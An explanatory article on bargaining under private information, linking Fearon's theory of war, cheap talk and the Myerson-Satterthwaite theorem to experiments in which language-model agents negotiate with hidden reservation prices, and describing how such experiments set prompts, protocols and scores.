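# Bargaining under private information in language-model negotiation experiments

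## What is bargaining under private information, and why is it linked to conflict?

Bargaining under private information is negotiation in which at least one side knows something that matters to the deal and the other side does not. For example, only the seller may know the lowest price she would accept, or only a government may know how much it would suffer before giving in. Economists have studied the problem in markets and political scientists in war, and both found that parties who reason well can still miss agreements that would have left each of them better off. Researchers have since given language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, private information and had them negotiate. Understanding those experiments requires a few terms from economics and an argument about the causes of war.

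### A sale with two hidden limits

Suppose a seller would accept $1.00 or more for an item, a buyer would pay up to $2.00, and neither knows the other's limit. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Any price between them, in what is called the bargaining range, leaves both people better off than no sale. The total gain from trading, called the surplus, is $2.00 minus $1.00, or $1.00, and the price determines only how they split it. At $1.30 the seller gains 30 cents and the buyer 70; at $1.80 the seller gains 80 cents and the buyer 20.

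If both people knew both limits, they would know a deal was possible, though they would still have to argue about the split. But the limits are private information, and each person has a reason to lie about their own. The seller does better if the buyer believes she needs $1.70, and the buyer does better if the seller believes he has only $1.30. A false or misleading statement of this kind, or an offer meant to mislead in the same way, is a misrepresentation. It is a bluff if it makes one's position look stronger than it is. If both stick to their stories, they part without a deal although there was a dollar to share. This is a deadlock, a negotiation that ends without agreement although the bargaining range was not empty.

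A deal can fail even when nobody lies. Suppose the buyer keeps his limit to himself and has to name a price. If he offers $1.10 instead of $1.50, he saves 40 cents if the seller accepts, but she is more likely to refuse, since for all he knows her limit is $1.40. A sensible buyer will often accept some of that risk, so he will sometimes lose a deal he would have been glad to make, even though his offer was reasonable given what he knew. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, attributes bargaining failures in general to this trade-off between asking for more and risking a refusal, and gives missed sales and avoidable wars as examples.

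The survey also gives an older example from economics, in which the hidden fact is the condition of a used car. The seller of a good car wants the buyer to know that it is good, but the buyer cannot rely on her word because the seller of a bad car would say the same. The incentive to lie can therefore prevent even an honest seller from selling a good car.

### Why costly wars are a puzzle

The link to war comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) started from the fact that wars keep happening even though they use up lives and money. Since both sides would avoid these losses by settling, there should be a settlement that gives each government what it expects from the war. Fearon argued that the usual explanations give reasons why a government might expect to gain by fighting, but do not explain why two governments fail to find such a settlement.

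In Fearon's illustration, two sides are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each side (half of $100, less the $20), so neither should accept less than $30 in the talks. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than fighting. The argument assumes that there is a true probability of winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the stakes finely enough. Fearon thought none of these assumptions especially strong, which raises the question of why rational governments would ever fight.

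The relevant explanation here is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it, and both are necessary. Suppose each side in the example is certain that it would win. War then looks worth $80 to each, and $100 can't be split so that both get $80. Rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so they can disagree this much only if each knows something the other does not, such as the quality of its own troops. But they could then share what they know, agree on the odds and settle. Private information therefore explains the war only if something, in this case the incentive to misrepresent it, stops the two sides from sharing it honestly.

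Fearon argues that governments cannot simply tell each other whether they would fight, because each wants a good settlement as well as peace. A government that would back down gains by sounding ready to fight. Its rivals know this, so they also discount such words from a government that means them. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia did go on to fight, but the warning did little to change minds in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Economists call messages cheap talk when they require no sacrifice to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked, and a spoken warning comes close to that. A government can be more believable if it does something expensive, such as mobilising troops, but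 this may itself raise the risk of war.

Governments also have reasons to hide strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese knew far more about their recently reformed army than the Russians did. They could not simply announce how good it was, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and a state that reveals its military secrets can expect to do worse in the fighting. Concealing strength, like bluffing, can keep the two sides from seeing a possible settlement.

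Fearon named two other possible causes of war. In a commitment problem, both sides know of a settlement they prefer to fighting, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it, and no authority can enforce it. With indivisible stakes, such as a throne only one prince can occupy, there may be no compromise both sides prefer to fighting.

Private information does not explain every war, since some wars start or continue even as uncertainty falls. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed to long civil wars, in which the fighters learn a great deal about each other within a few years but keep fighting, and to Britain, which went to war in 1939 as it became more confident about what sort of adversary Hitler was. Powell still thought private information was important in the early stages of such conflicts, but he attributed the rest to commitment problems. His objection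 applies to any failed negotiation, because parties with private information may fail to agree for other reasons.

### How far a sale resembles a conflict

The two examples fit together closely enough to lay side by side.

| | The sale | The conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | $1.00 for the seller, $2.00 for the buyer | $30 for each side, the worst settlement it prefers to fighting |
| Hidden fact behind it | What the good is worth to each person | Each side's strength and resolve |
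| Result if talks fail | No sale | War |
| What failure costs | The surplus of $1.00 | The $40 that the two sides together spend on fighting |

Resolve here means how much a side is willing to bear to get what it wants. Like a seller with a high limit, a side with high resolve needs a better offer before agreement is worthwhile. A government that exaggerates its resolve is therefore doing the same thing as the seller who claims to need $1.70.

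A failed sale resembles conflict only loosely. When a sale fails, the seller keeps the good and the buyer keeps the money, so they lose only what they would have gained by trading. Fighting, as Powell stressed, usually destroys part of the thing in dispute, leaving less to divide. A lawsuit lies in between, since people who fail to settle must pay for a trial. Fearon noted that legal scholars had explained costly trials in much the same way as he explained war.

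A sale also differs from Fearon's basic case because there may be no deal that both sides would accept. There, the losses from war guarantee that some agreement is better for both sides than fighting. But if a seller needs at least $2.50 and a buyer can pay at most $2.00, walking away is the right result, and it would be wrong to count it as a failed negotiation.

The seller knows her own reservation price exactly, but a government cannot be sure of its own, because its prospects in a war depend partly on its enemy's secret strength. In this respect it is more like the buyer of the used car, who cannot tell what the car is worth to him without knowing the seller's secret.

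### From states to AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group based in London, did much to apply the argument to AI. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), took Fearon's three causes as a starting point for thinking about conflict between very powerful AI systems. It then used an argument from Powell to set aside one of the three, indivisible stakes. If two countries agree on each side's chance of winning a territory, they can hold a lottery with those odds instead of fighting. Each has the same chance of getting the territory as in a war, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

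*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines whether more capable systems would be too intelligent to end up in costly conflict. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities about as broad as a human's.) The paper defines costly conflict as any outcome that is worse, in the view of everyone involved, than some other possible outcome, so the term can cover a missed sale as well as a war.

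Clifton and colleagues thought that rational agents could end up in conflict in three main ways. The agents may hold private information and have no incentive to disclose it. They may be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement. Or they may miscoordinate, as when each binds itself in advance to a demand incompatible with the other's. Fearon left miscoordination off his list because he assumed that parties would find a good arrangement whenever one was available. Intelligence alone does not solve the problem of private information, since an intelligent agent that does not know the other side's limit still has to weigh a better price against a higher risk of refusal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly concludes that these failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them by default.

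There is also reason for optimism, because an AI system, unlike a person, might be able to prove what it wants and what it would accept by letting a counterpart inspect a copy of it. If parties can prove their private information and cannot fake the proof, that information may come out without anyone forcing disclosure, a process economists call unraveling. In the sale, a buyer who cannot pay more than $1.20 will prove it, because the proof gets him a low price. The seller then assumes that any buyer who stays silent can pay more. Buyers with the next-lowest limits now gain by proving theirs, and this continues up the scale until staying silent reveals a high limit.

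Unraveling can fail when a proof reveals too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, described a country that could prove its army's strength only by admitting foreign inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. A strong country may then prefer to stay silent, and war can follow even though full disclosure was possible. They proposed conditional disclosure, in which a party reveals its secret only to a counterpart that has already bound itself to a particular agreement. They proved that when every party can do this, there is an efficient arrangement that no party gains by leaving alone.

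It is uncertain whether real systems would get that far. Clifton and colleagues worried that building a more transparent system might take time that a developer in a race could not spare, and that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they could inspect one another. They added that a very complex system's willingness to fight may be too intricate for anyone to verify. Goldstein was more pessimistic about conflict between AI systems and people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he argued that information failures are especially likely there because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret.

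DiGiovanni and Clifton described the abilities used in their proof as out of reach for the systems of the time. A language-model agent that negotiates through ordinary messages lacks these abilities. It can only state its limit, and the other agent has to decide whether to believe it, much as Berlin had to decide whether to believe St. Petersburg.

Language-model agents with hidden information might state their limits honestly, bluff, or hold out so long that they lose deals both sides wanted. How much of this behavior comes from the incentive to misrepresent, and how much from a model's training or the wording of its instructions?

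## What does theory predict rational bargainers will do with hidden information?

We can judge how far the incentive to misrepresent explains an agent's behavior only if we know what that incentive alone would produce in bargainers who make no mistakes and care only about their own payoff. Game theorists work this out by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and matching beliefs in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. The answer depends on each side's prior, meaning what it believes about the other's private information before bargaining starts. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, pointed out that if agents know nothing about each other's limits, the negotiation is not a well-defined game, and game theorists can't make an exact prediction.

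### A war over a hidden cost

In Fearon's small model of his argument, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, and x is the share that A ends up with. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, in the same units as the prize. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.

A prefers a settlement to war if its share, x, is more than p − c_A. B keeps 1 − x, so it prefers a settlement to war if x is less than p + c_B. The bargaining range therefore runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, and its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war. In the earlier $100 example, p was 0.5 and each side's cost was 0.2, so the range was 0.3 to 0.7.

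These costs are relative to what is at stake, so a state that cares little about the issue has a high cost even if it would lose few soldiers. A low c_B therefore means that B has high resolve.

Now let p be 0.6 and c_A be 0.1, so that war is worth 0.5 to A. B is either tough, with a cost of 0.05, or weak, with a cost of 0.3, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B must either accept it or fight. A tough B will concede up to 0.65, and a weak B up to 0.9.

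| A's demand | If B is tough | If B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Peace: A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 | Peace: A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 |
| 0.90 | War: worth 0.50 to A, 0.35 to B | Peace: A gets 0.90, B gets 0.10 |

A's only sensible demands are 0.65 and 0.9. If A asks for less than 0.65, it gives up something that either kind of B would have conceded. If it asks for something between 0.65 and 0.9, it runs the same risk of war as it would by asking for 0.9, but gets less if B accepts.

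Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B is weak. Demanding 0.65 is safe and yields 0.65. Demanding 0.9 yields 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 + 0.4q, which is more than 0.65 whenever q is above 0.375. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, demanding 0.9 yields 0.70 on average, so A should do it. Half the time, this correct choice leads to a war that leaves the two sides with 0.15 less between them, although any share for A between 0.5 and 0.65 would have been better for both.

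Powell called this a risk-return trade-off. A's choice depends partly on its own costs. If c_A were 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would gamble only when q was above about 0.58. Fearon proved a more general version, in which B's cost can take any value in a continuous range. Under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's own costs are not too large. He used the result to dispute the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the example, war can follow even though A and B agree exactly on who is likely to win.

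### Why a claim to be tough changes nothing

A cannot learn B's type by asking. Suppose A believed the answer, and demanded 0.65 from a B that claimed to be tough and 0.9 from a B that admitted to being weak. A weak B would get 0.35 by lying and 0.10 by telling the truth, so both types would claim to be tough, and A would be left with the q it started with. If q is 0.5, A still demands 0.9, and a tough B ends up at war even though it told the truth.

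Changing the wording doesn't help, because a weak B will choose whichever statement brings the smallest demand. Fearon proved that if B loses nothing by making the announcement, then in any equilibrium where A does not pick its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, so the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. He suspected that A never randomizes in equilibrium, which would make the result cover every equilibrium, but he could not prove it. The result can change if B loses something by making the announcement, or if the parties meet often enough in similar circumstances for a reputation to be worth protecting.

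Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to give Sally a demanding or an undemanding job when only she knows how able she is. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

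*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between, where the informed party's interests partly conflict with the listener's. The informed party will report only which part of the range of possible values the truth falls in.

For example, suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and she always wants the firm to think she is 0.1 more able than she is. The firm can't trust an exact figure, because she would add 0.1, the firm would subtract it, and she would add more. But she can credibly say whether her ability is above or below 0.3. The firm takes "below" to mean 0.15 on average and "above" to mean 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she would like to pass for 0.4, which is equally far from both. If it is lower she does better by saying "below", and if it is higher she does better by saying "above", so she has no reason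 to lie. If she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the firm couldn't trust even a vague answer like this.

The weak B in the war example wants to seem as tough as possible, whatever the truth, rather than just slightly tougher than it is. Talk may still be useful when the two sides share an interest, such as not wasting time. Fearon cited work by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which cheap talk can credibly signal that a party is willing to negotiate seriously, which then affects the price.

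There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody listens. If the firm ignores Sally, she has no reason to say anything informative, and if what she says is uninformative, the firm is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin thought this an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other.

### A sale in which both sides hide their limits

Only B had a secret in the war example, but in most sales both sides have one. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies the simplest version, in which a buyer and a seller each submit one sealed offer. In the standard form of the game, they trade at the price halfway between the two offers if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price.

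The buyer's reservation price is v and the seller's is c. Each is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1.00, independently of the other, and both people know this. In half of all cases, v is above c, so a profitable deal exists.

Honest bidding can't last because each side can gain by misstating its limit. Against a seller who honestly asks for her own limit, a buyer whose limit is 90 cents does better to bid 60 cents than 90. If he bids 90 cents, he trades nine times in ten at an average price of 67.5 cents, for an expected gain of about 20 cents. If he bids 60 cents, he trades only six times in ten, but at an average price of 45 cents, for an expected gain of 27 cents. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than her limit, and each has to allow for the other's exaggeration.

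These adjustments are in balance when the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. To check the buyer's side, suppose the seller follows her formula. Her asking price is then equally likely to be anywhere between 1/4 and 11/12, so a bid of b succeeds with probability 3/2 × (b − 1/4), and the price averages 3b/4 + 1/16 when it does. The buyer's expected gain is

3/2 × (b − 1/4) × (v − 3b/4 − 1/16),

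which is largest when b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same calculation for the seller gives her formula, so neither can gain by departing from this pair of strategies alone.

Under these formulas, a buyer with a limit of 90 cents bids about 68 cents and a seller with a limit of 30 cents asks for 45, so they trade at about 57 cents. A buyer with a limit of 60 cents bids about 48 and a seller with a limit of 45 asks for 55, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 15 cents. In general, the bid reaches the asking price only if v − c is at least 1/4, so any deal worth less than 25 cents is lost.

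Bargainers with the most to gain also misstate their limits the most. The buyer with the 90-cent limit understates it by 22 cents, while a buyer with a 50-cent limit understates it by only 8.

Trade takes place in 9/32 of all cases, or about 28%, although it would be profitable in 50%. The deal rate (the share of negotiations that end in agreement) is therefore only 56% where a profitable deal exists. But the lost deals would have produced an average surplus of only about 12 cents, compared with 50 cents for the completed ones, so the two sides together still collect 27/32 of the possible surplus, or 84%. An experimenter will therefore find far more failure here by counting deals than by measuring surplus.

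This game has other equilibria. In one, everyone willing to trade at 50 cents names that price, and the rest name prices the other side won't accept. Trade then happens in a quarter of cases and yields three quarters of the possible surplus. In another, every buyer bids nothing and every seller asks for $1.00, and neither side can gain by changing its price alone. Theory does not determine which equilibrium a given pair will play, so it is more reliable for setting an upper limit on how well they can do.

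### Why no set of rules saves every deal

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can save every thin deal, even if the rules allow more rounds, free conversation or a mediator.

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object. Each person privately knows his or her own reservation price. The two prices are statistically independent, and each can fall anywhere within an interval that overlaps the other's. Both people care only about their expected gain in money. Either may refuse to take part after learning his or her own reservation price, and no outsider puts in any money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

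People can haggle in endless ways, so Myerson and Satterthwaite used the revelation principle to cover every procedure at once. The principle replaces the negotiation with an imaginary mediator who asks both people for their limits in private, works out what each would have done in the original negotiation, and carries out the result. If a buyer could gain by lying to this mediator, he could also have gained in the original negotiation by acting as though his limit were different, so the original negotiation would not have been in equilibrium. Any result that bargainers can reach in equilibrium can therefore be reached by a mediator to whom both report honestly, and a proof only has to cover mediators of this kind.

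A buyer will report his true limit if the report has no effect on the price he pays. One way to arrange this is to charge him the seller's reported limit. His own report then decides only whether the sale happens, and he wants it to happen exactly when his limit is above hers. The seller will be honest for the same reason if she receives the buyer's reported limit. If his limit is 90 cents and hers is 30, he pays 30 and she receives 90. Each gains 60 cents, but the sale creates only 60 cents of surplus in total, so someone has to supply the other 60.

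An entry fee cannot cover the shortfall. A buyer whose limit is close to zero expects to gain almost nothing from taking part and would refuse to pay. The mediator cannot charge only buyers with high limits, because they would pretend to have low ones. Other schemes that produce honest reports and efficient trade do no better, since they give each person the same expected gain, apart from a fixed fee or bonus. When both limits are spread evenly from 0 to $1.00, the shortfall averages about 17 cents per negotiation, equal to the entire expected gain from trade.

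For that case, Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no rules can achieve more than the 84% of the surplus collected in the sealed-bid game. They showed that in any equilibrium, under any rules, completed deals must have an average surplus of at least 50 cents, which is easy to check against data. The average over all profitable pairs is only 33 cents, so a group of agents that completes nearly every profitable deal will average close to 33 cents and cannot be playing an equilibrium of the game as described.

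The theorem holds only for bargainers who lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin cited an experiment by Kathleen Valley and colleagues in which people who could talk before bargaining collected more than the theoretical maximum. They explained that some people tell the truth even when it hurts them, and added that people in general seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should.

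The theorem also has exceptions within the theory. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example where the seller's limit is either $1 or $4, the buyer's is either $0 or $3, and all of these are equally likely. Trading at $2 whenever both are willing then completes every profitable deal, so the theorem may not apply to an experiment that draws limits from a short list. The survey *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) lists other exceptions. Efficient trade may be possible if the two limits are correlated, and it is possible if the parties know each other's limits and are unsure only about each other's patience. Adding traders also helps. In a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, doubling both cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* describes natural examples in which trade can be efficient when a person's well-being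 doesn't rise in a straight line with money.

Even where the theorem applies, the loss need not be large. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, McAfee (2007) found that if the parties can only accept or reject a price set in advance, they lose at most half of the possible surplus when the seller's median limit is below the buyer's.

### When everyone knows that a deal exists

The theorem depends on overlapping priors, which means that the buyer's and seller's possible reservation prices overlap, so a profitable deal may or may not exist. Suppose instead that every possible buyer values the good at more than $1.00, every possible seller would accept less, and both sides know this. They can then trade at $1.00, even though their exact limits remain private. As Ausubel and colleagues noted, nothing either person says affects the price, so neither has a reason to lie, and no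 deal is lost.

Bargainers may still not choose such a price, as the war example shows. A needs at least 0.5, a tough B will concede up to 0.65 and a weak B up to 0.9. Everyone would therefore accept a division at 0.6, which equals A's chance of winning, and B would not have to reveal anything. A does not offer it because A makes the demand and can get more, either 0.65 for certain or a gamble worth 0.70. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't explain this war, because a rule fixing the division at 0.6 would prevent it, but A has the power to make demands and prefers a different rule.

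A known price also fails if one side's secret determines what the deal is worth to the other, as with the used car. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth any amount between nothing and $1,000 to its owner, and is always worth 50% more to the buyer. Every car should change hands, since the buyer always values it more. But if the buyer offers $600, only owners who value their cars at $600 or less will accept. Those cars are worth an average of $300 to their owners and $450 to the buyer, so he loses $150 on average. He would lose money on average at any other price too, and Ausubel and colleagues explained that no bargaining procedure can produce any trade in this case. Trade becomes fully efficient only if the buyer values each car at least twice as highly as its owner does.

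### Delay as a way of proving a limit

In 7/32 of all cases in the sealed-bid game, the two offers reveal that a profitable deal exists, and the rules still require both people to walk away. This is artificial, because real bargainers would try again. But if they expect a second chance, they will make less generous first offers.

Ausubel and colleagues showed that the theorem carries over to bargaining over time if both sides discount the future at the same rate. Allowing more rounds therefore changes the form of the loss without removing it, because some deals that would otherwise never happen are made late, when they are worth less.

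Delay can also convey information that words can't. Suppose a seller whose limit is $1.00 will take $1.50 from a buyer who settles at once, or $1.15 from one who has held out for six rounds, and that each round reduces the value of a deal by a tenth. A buyer with a limit of $2.00 gains 50 cents by settling now. Waiting would get him a better price, but the delay would reduce his gain from 85 cents to 45, so he settles. A buyer with a limit of $1.30 would lose money at $1.50 but still gains 8 cents by waiting. Holding out for six rounds therefore proves that a buyer's limit is low. Five rounds would not be enough, because the buyer with the $2.00 limit would then gain slightly more by waiting than by settling. By the time the seller and the buyer with the lower limit agree, the delay has reduced their surplus from 30 cents to 16.

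Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) developed this idea into a full model in which both sides have private information and take turns making offers. The side that expects a large gain is more impatient and concedes earlier. Every profitable deal eventually goes through, but only after a costly delay. Kennan and Wilson (1993) surveyed this kind of theory. Economists have used it to explain strikes and long lawsuits, in which the parties would have been better off agreeing to the same terms at the start.

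In conflict, hidden information can similarly lead to war or to a long negotiation, depending partly on whether the states can keep negotiating after one rejects a demand. In Fearon's model, B must accept the demand or fight. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008), in *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, analyzed a model in which the two states can keep negotiating, and found that they can reach agreement after some delay.

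The uninformed side can use time as well. A seller can open with a high price, which only buyers with high limits will accept, and then lower it for the rest. This is screening, which means making offers that different types of opponent will answer differently in order to learn which type one faces. But buyers who expect the price to drop soon will wait for it, so the seller may have to start low, and agreement comes quickly. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, calculated the equilibrium for a game in which a buyer with private information about demand bargains with an uninformed seller. In that equilibrium, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average. Theory therefore predicts some costly delay, but little in a game like this one.

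### What a secret is worth to its owner

The side with private information usually does better than it would if the other side knew everything. Suppose a seller who would accept any price above zero can make one final offer to a buyer whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1.00. If she knows his limit, she charges just under it, and he gains almost nothing. If she doesn't know it, her best price is 50 cents, which he accepts half the time. His expected gain rises from almost nothing to 12.5 cents, while hers falls from about 50 cents to 25. The remaining 12.5 cents is lost because some sales that would have benefited both of them don't happen.

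A secret is no advantage to someone who would like to share it and can't, such as the owner of a good used car.

This changes if information becomes verifiable. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes two traditions in the theory of communication. In one, following Crawford and Sobel, people can say anything. In the other, they can withhold information but cannot lie about it, and the unraveling described earlier happens in this setting. If a tough B could prove that it was tough, A would demand 0.65 from it and 0.9 from a B that stayed silent, since A would take silence as a sign of weakness. There would then be no war. With the two types equally likely, A's average payoff would rise from 0.70 to 0.775, an increase equal to the average loss from the wars avoided. A weak B would gain nothing, and if A had been playing safe, the weak B would lose the 0.25 it used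 to get by hiding.

Agents that behave as the theory describes should do the following in an experiment:

- They exaggerate. Sellers ask for more than their limit, buyers offer less than theirs, and parties to a conflict claim more resolve than they have. Buyers with high limits and sellers with low ones exaggerate most.
- They discount what they hear. A statement about a limit that nobody can check has little or no effect on the other side's next offer.
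- They lose deals with a thin surplus when priors overlap, and complete those with a large one.
- They delay even though waiting is costly, and those with the least to gain from a deal hold out longest.
- They lose less when they can verify each other's information, though some of those who had profited from secrecy end up worse off.

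## How do experiments give a language model a hidden valuation?

To test these predictions, researchers have to give a language model a reservation price, because the model has no use for the item and no money to lose. They state it in the prompt, the written instructions the model receives before it acts. Most call the seller's reservation price its cost and the buyer's its value.

### One negotiation from prompt to score

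Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, published their full prompt for a simple sale. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 60. The seller's prompt then contains:

- its role and its secret: it is selling one item, its private cost is 40, and a sale at price p pays it p − 40
- a prior: costs and values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100
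- its objective: to maximize its own expected payoff, with no extra reward for agreement, equality or fairness
- the rules, the current offer, the conversation so far and the number of messages left.

The buyer gets a matching prompt with its own valuation. On each turn, an agent returns a decision (propose, accept or reject), a price if it is proposing one, a public message and private reasoning. The program passes everything except the reasoning to the other agent. A seller might reason that any price above 40 is profitable, propose 70, and tell the buyer that it would lose money on anything less. The buyer would see only the proposal and the message.

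The negotiation ends when one agent accepts the other's offer, when one rejects it outright, or when they reach the message limit. The program then calculates the payoffs. If the buyer accepts a price of 55, the seller earns 15 and the buyer earns 5. If they don't agree, both earn nothing.

The program also blocks any deal that would leave an agent with a loss. In one negotiation, a buyer running on Claude Sonnet 5 had a value of 41.4 and accepted a price of 55, although it had concluded in its private reasoning that it would lose 13.6 and should reject. The program blocked the deal, so both sides scored zero.

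Other experiments put more into the prompt. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gave each agent a short persona, such as a budget-conscious shopper, and explained its reservation price as the price at which it could always trade on the open market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) added negotiating advice, including a suggestion to open aggressively. An aggressive opening in that experiment may therefore come from the advice as well as the incentive to exaggerate.

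How researchers choose the hidden numbers determines which theoretical predictions apply. Bergemann and colleagues included items for which no profitable deal existed, and the agents had to find this out. Erdogan and colleagues discarded such cases but did not tell the agents they had done so. Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew the seller's and buyer's limits from ranges that meet without overlapping. For a bag of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. Every possible buyer and seller could accept $2.10, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem gives no reason for these deals to fail.

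### Four ways to make an offer

In the sale above, the agents make alternating offers. One proposes a price, and the other accepts it, rejects it or makes a counteroffer. Researchers can see how quickly each side concedes, whether it helps to go first, and whether an agent turns down a price it should have taken. Limiting the agents to two messages reduces the negotiation to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, like the one B faced in the war example.

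Miceli-Barone and colleagues used simultaneous offers instead. In each of up to six rounds, both agents name a price without seeing the other's, as in the sealed-bid game described earlier. If the bid is below the asking price, the agents see each other's offers and try again. The opening offers can't be reactions to each other, so they show how far each agent exaggerates based on what it knew at the start. But an agent never has a definite price to accept or refuse, so this protocol is less useful for testing whether agents turn down good offers.

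A third possibility is free dialogue, which Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) used in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*. Two agents haggled in ordinary sentences while another model read the conversation and judged whether they had reached a deal. This method is the closest to human haggling and leaves the most room for persuasion, but its results depend on how accurately the other model judges the conversation.

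Bergemann and colleagues had their agents act through tool calls, which are commands that a program carries out. One command makes an offer, another accepts or rejects the other side's offer, a third sends a message and a fourth ends the negotiation. The agents still take turns, but the program records each action separately, so the researchers could score 15,000 negotiations automatically and distinguish agents that walked away from agents that ran out of time.

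Researchers also have to choose an opponent. Many use self-play, in which copies of the same model take both sides, but a model that agrees easily with itself may do worse against others. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also paired different models with each other, and models with people, in scenarios from business-school courses. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses a programmed opponent, so researchers can change how urgently it needs a deal while keeping both reservation prices the same.

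### Why offers are separate from talk

Suppose a buyer writes, "I've seen these for 50, but could you do 55 with delivery?" The buyer may be offering 55 or only asking. Bergemann and colleagues called this the measurement problem of free dialogue, because researchers can't reliably calculate payoffs or concessions without knowing which prices are binding. Fu and colleagues corrected the mistakes of the model they used to read the dialogues until it was right about 90% of the time, but found that it recognized deals more easily than failures. Such errors are a serious problem in a study of deadlock because they make failed negotiations look successful.

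Separating messages from offers also matches the theory, in which a message is cheap talk and an offer commits the agent if the other side accepts. A seller with a cost of 40 that asks for 70 has exaggerated through its offer, and if it adds that its cost is 65, it has also lied. Researchers with separate records can count exaggerated offers and lies separately. They can also rerun the negotiation without messages to find out whether the messages made any difference, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did.

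### Scoring the result

When a seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer with a value of 60 settle at 55, they create a surplus of 20. The seller gets 15 of this, a surplus share of 75%, and the buyer gets the other 25%.

Erdogan and colleagues used a single score for both agreement and balance, the normalized Nash score. For a cost c, a value v and a price p, it is

4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)².

The formula multiplies the two sides' gains and scales the result so that an even split scores 1. At a price of 55, the score is 4 × 5 × 15 / 400, or 0.75.

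| Outcome | Seller's share | Buyer's share | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Deal at 55 | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Deal at 59 | 95% | 5% | 0.19 |
| No deal | None | None | 0 |

A low average is ambiguous. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the negotiations ended in deadlock and the rest in an even split, or that all of them ended in a deal at about 57. Erdogan and colleagues therefore also reported how often the agents agreed, and they scored the best offer made in each negotiation. If an agent proposed 50 but the negotiation ended without a deal, the agents had found a good settlement and failed to accept it.

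The deal rate can also mislead if it combines items that have a profitable deal with items that don't. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, each pairing of models negotiated over 400 items for which a profitable deal existed and 200 for which none did. A pair that closed 360 of the first group and 20 of the second would have deal rates of 90% and 10%. The combined rate of 63% would include those 20 as successes, even though they would be losing deals, which leave at least one party worse off than no agreement. Bergemann and colleagues counted losing deals, while Erdogan and colleagues blocked them, so the same mistake appears in the Erdogan data as a failure to agree.

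Some measures describe how the agents bargained. A seller with a cost of 40 that opens at 70 is asking for 1.75 times its cost. If it then drops to 55, it has given up half the profit it first asked for. Liang and Xu measured the surplus before and after allowing for the cost of delay.

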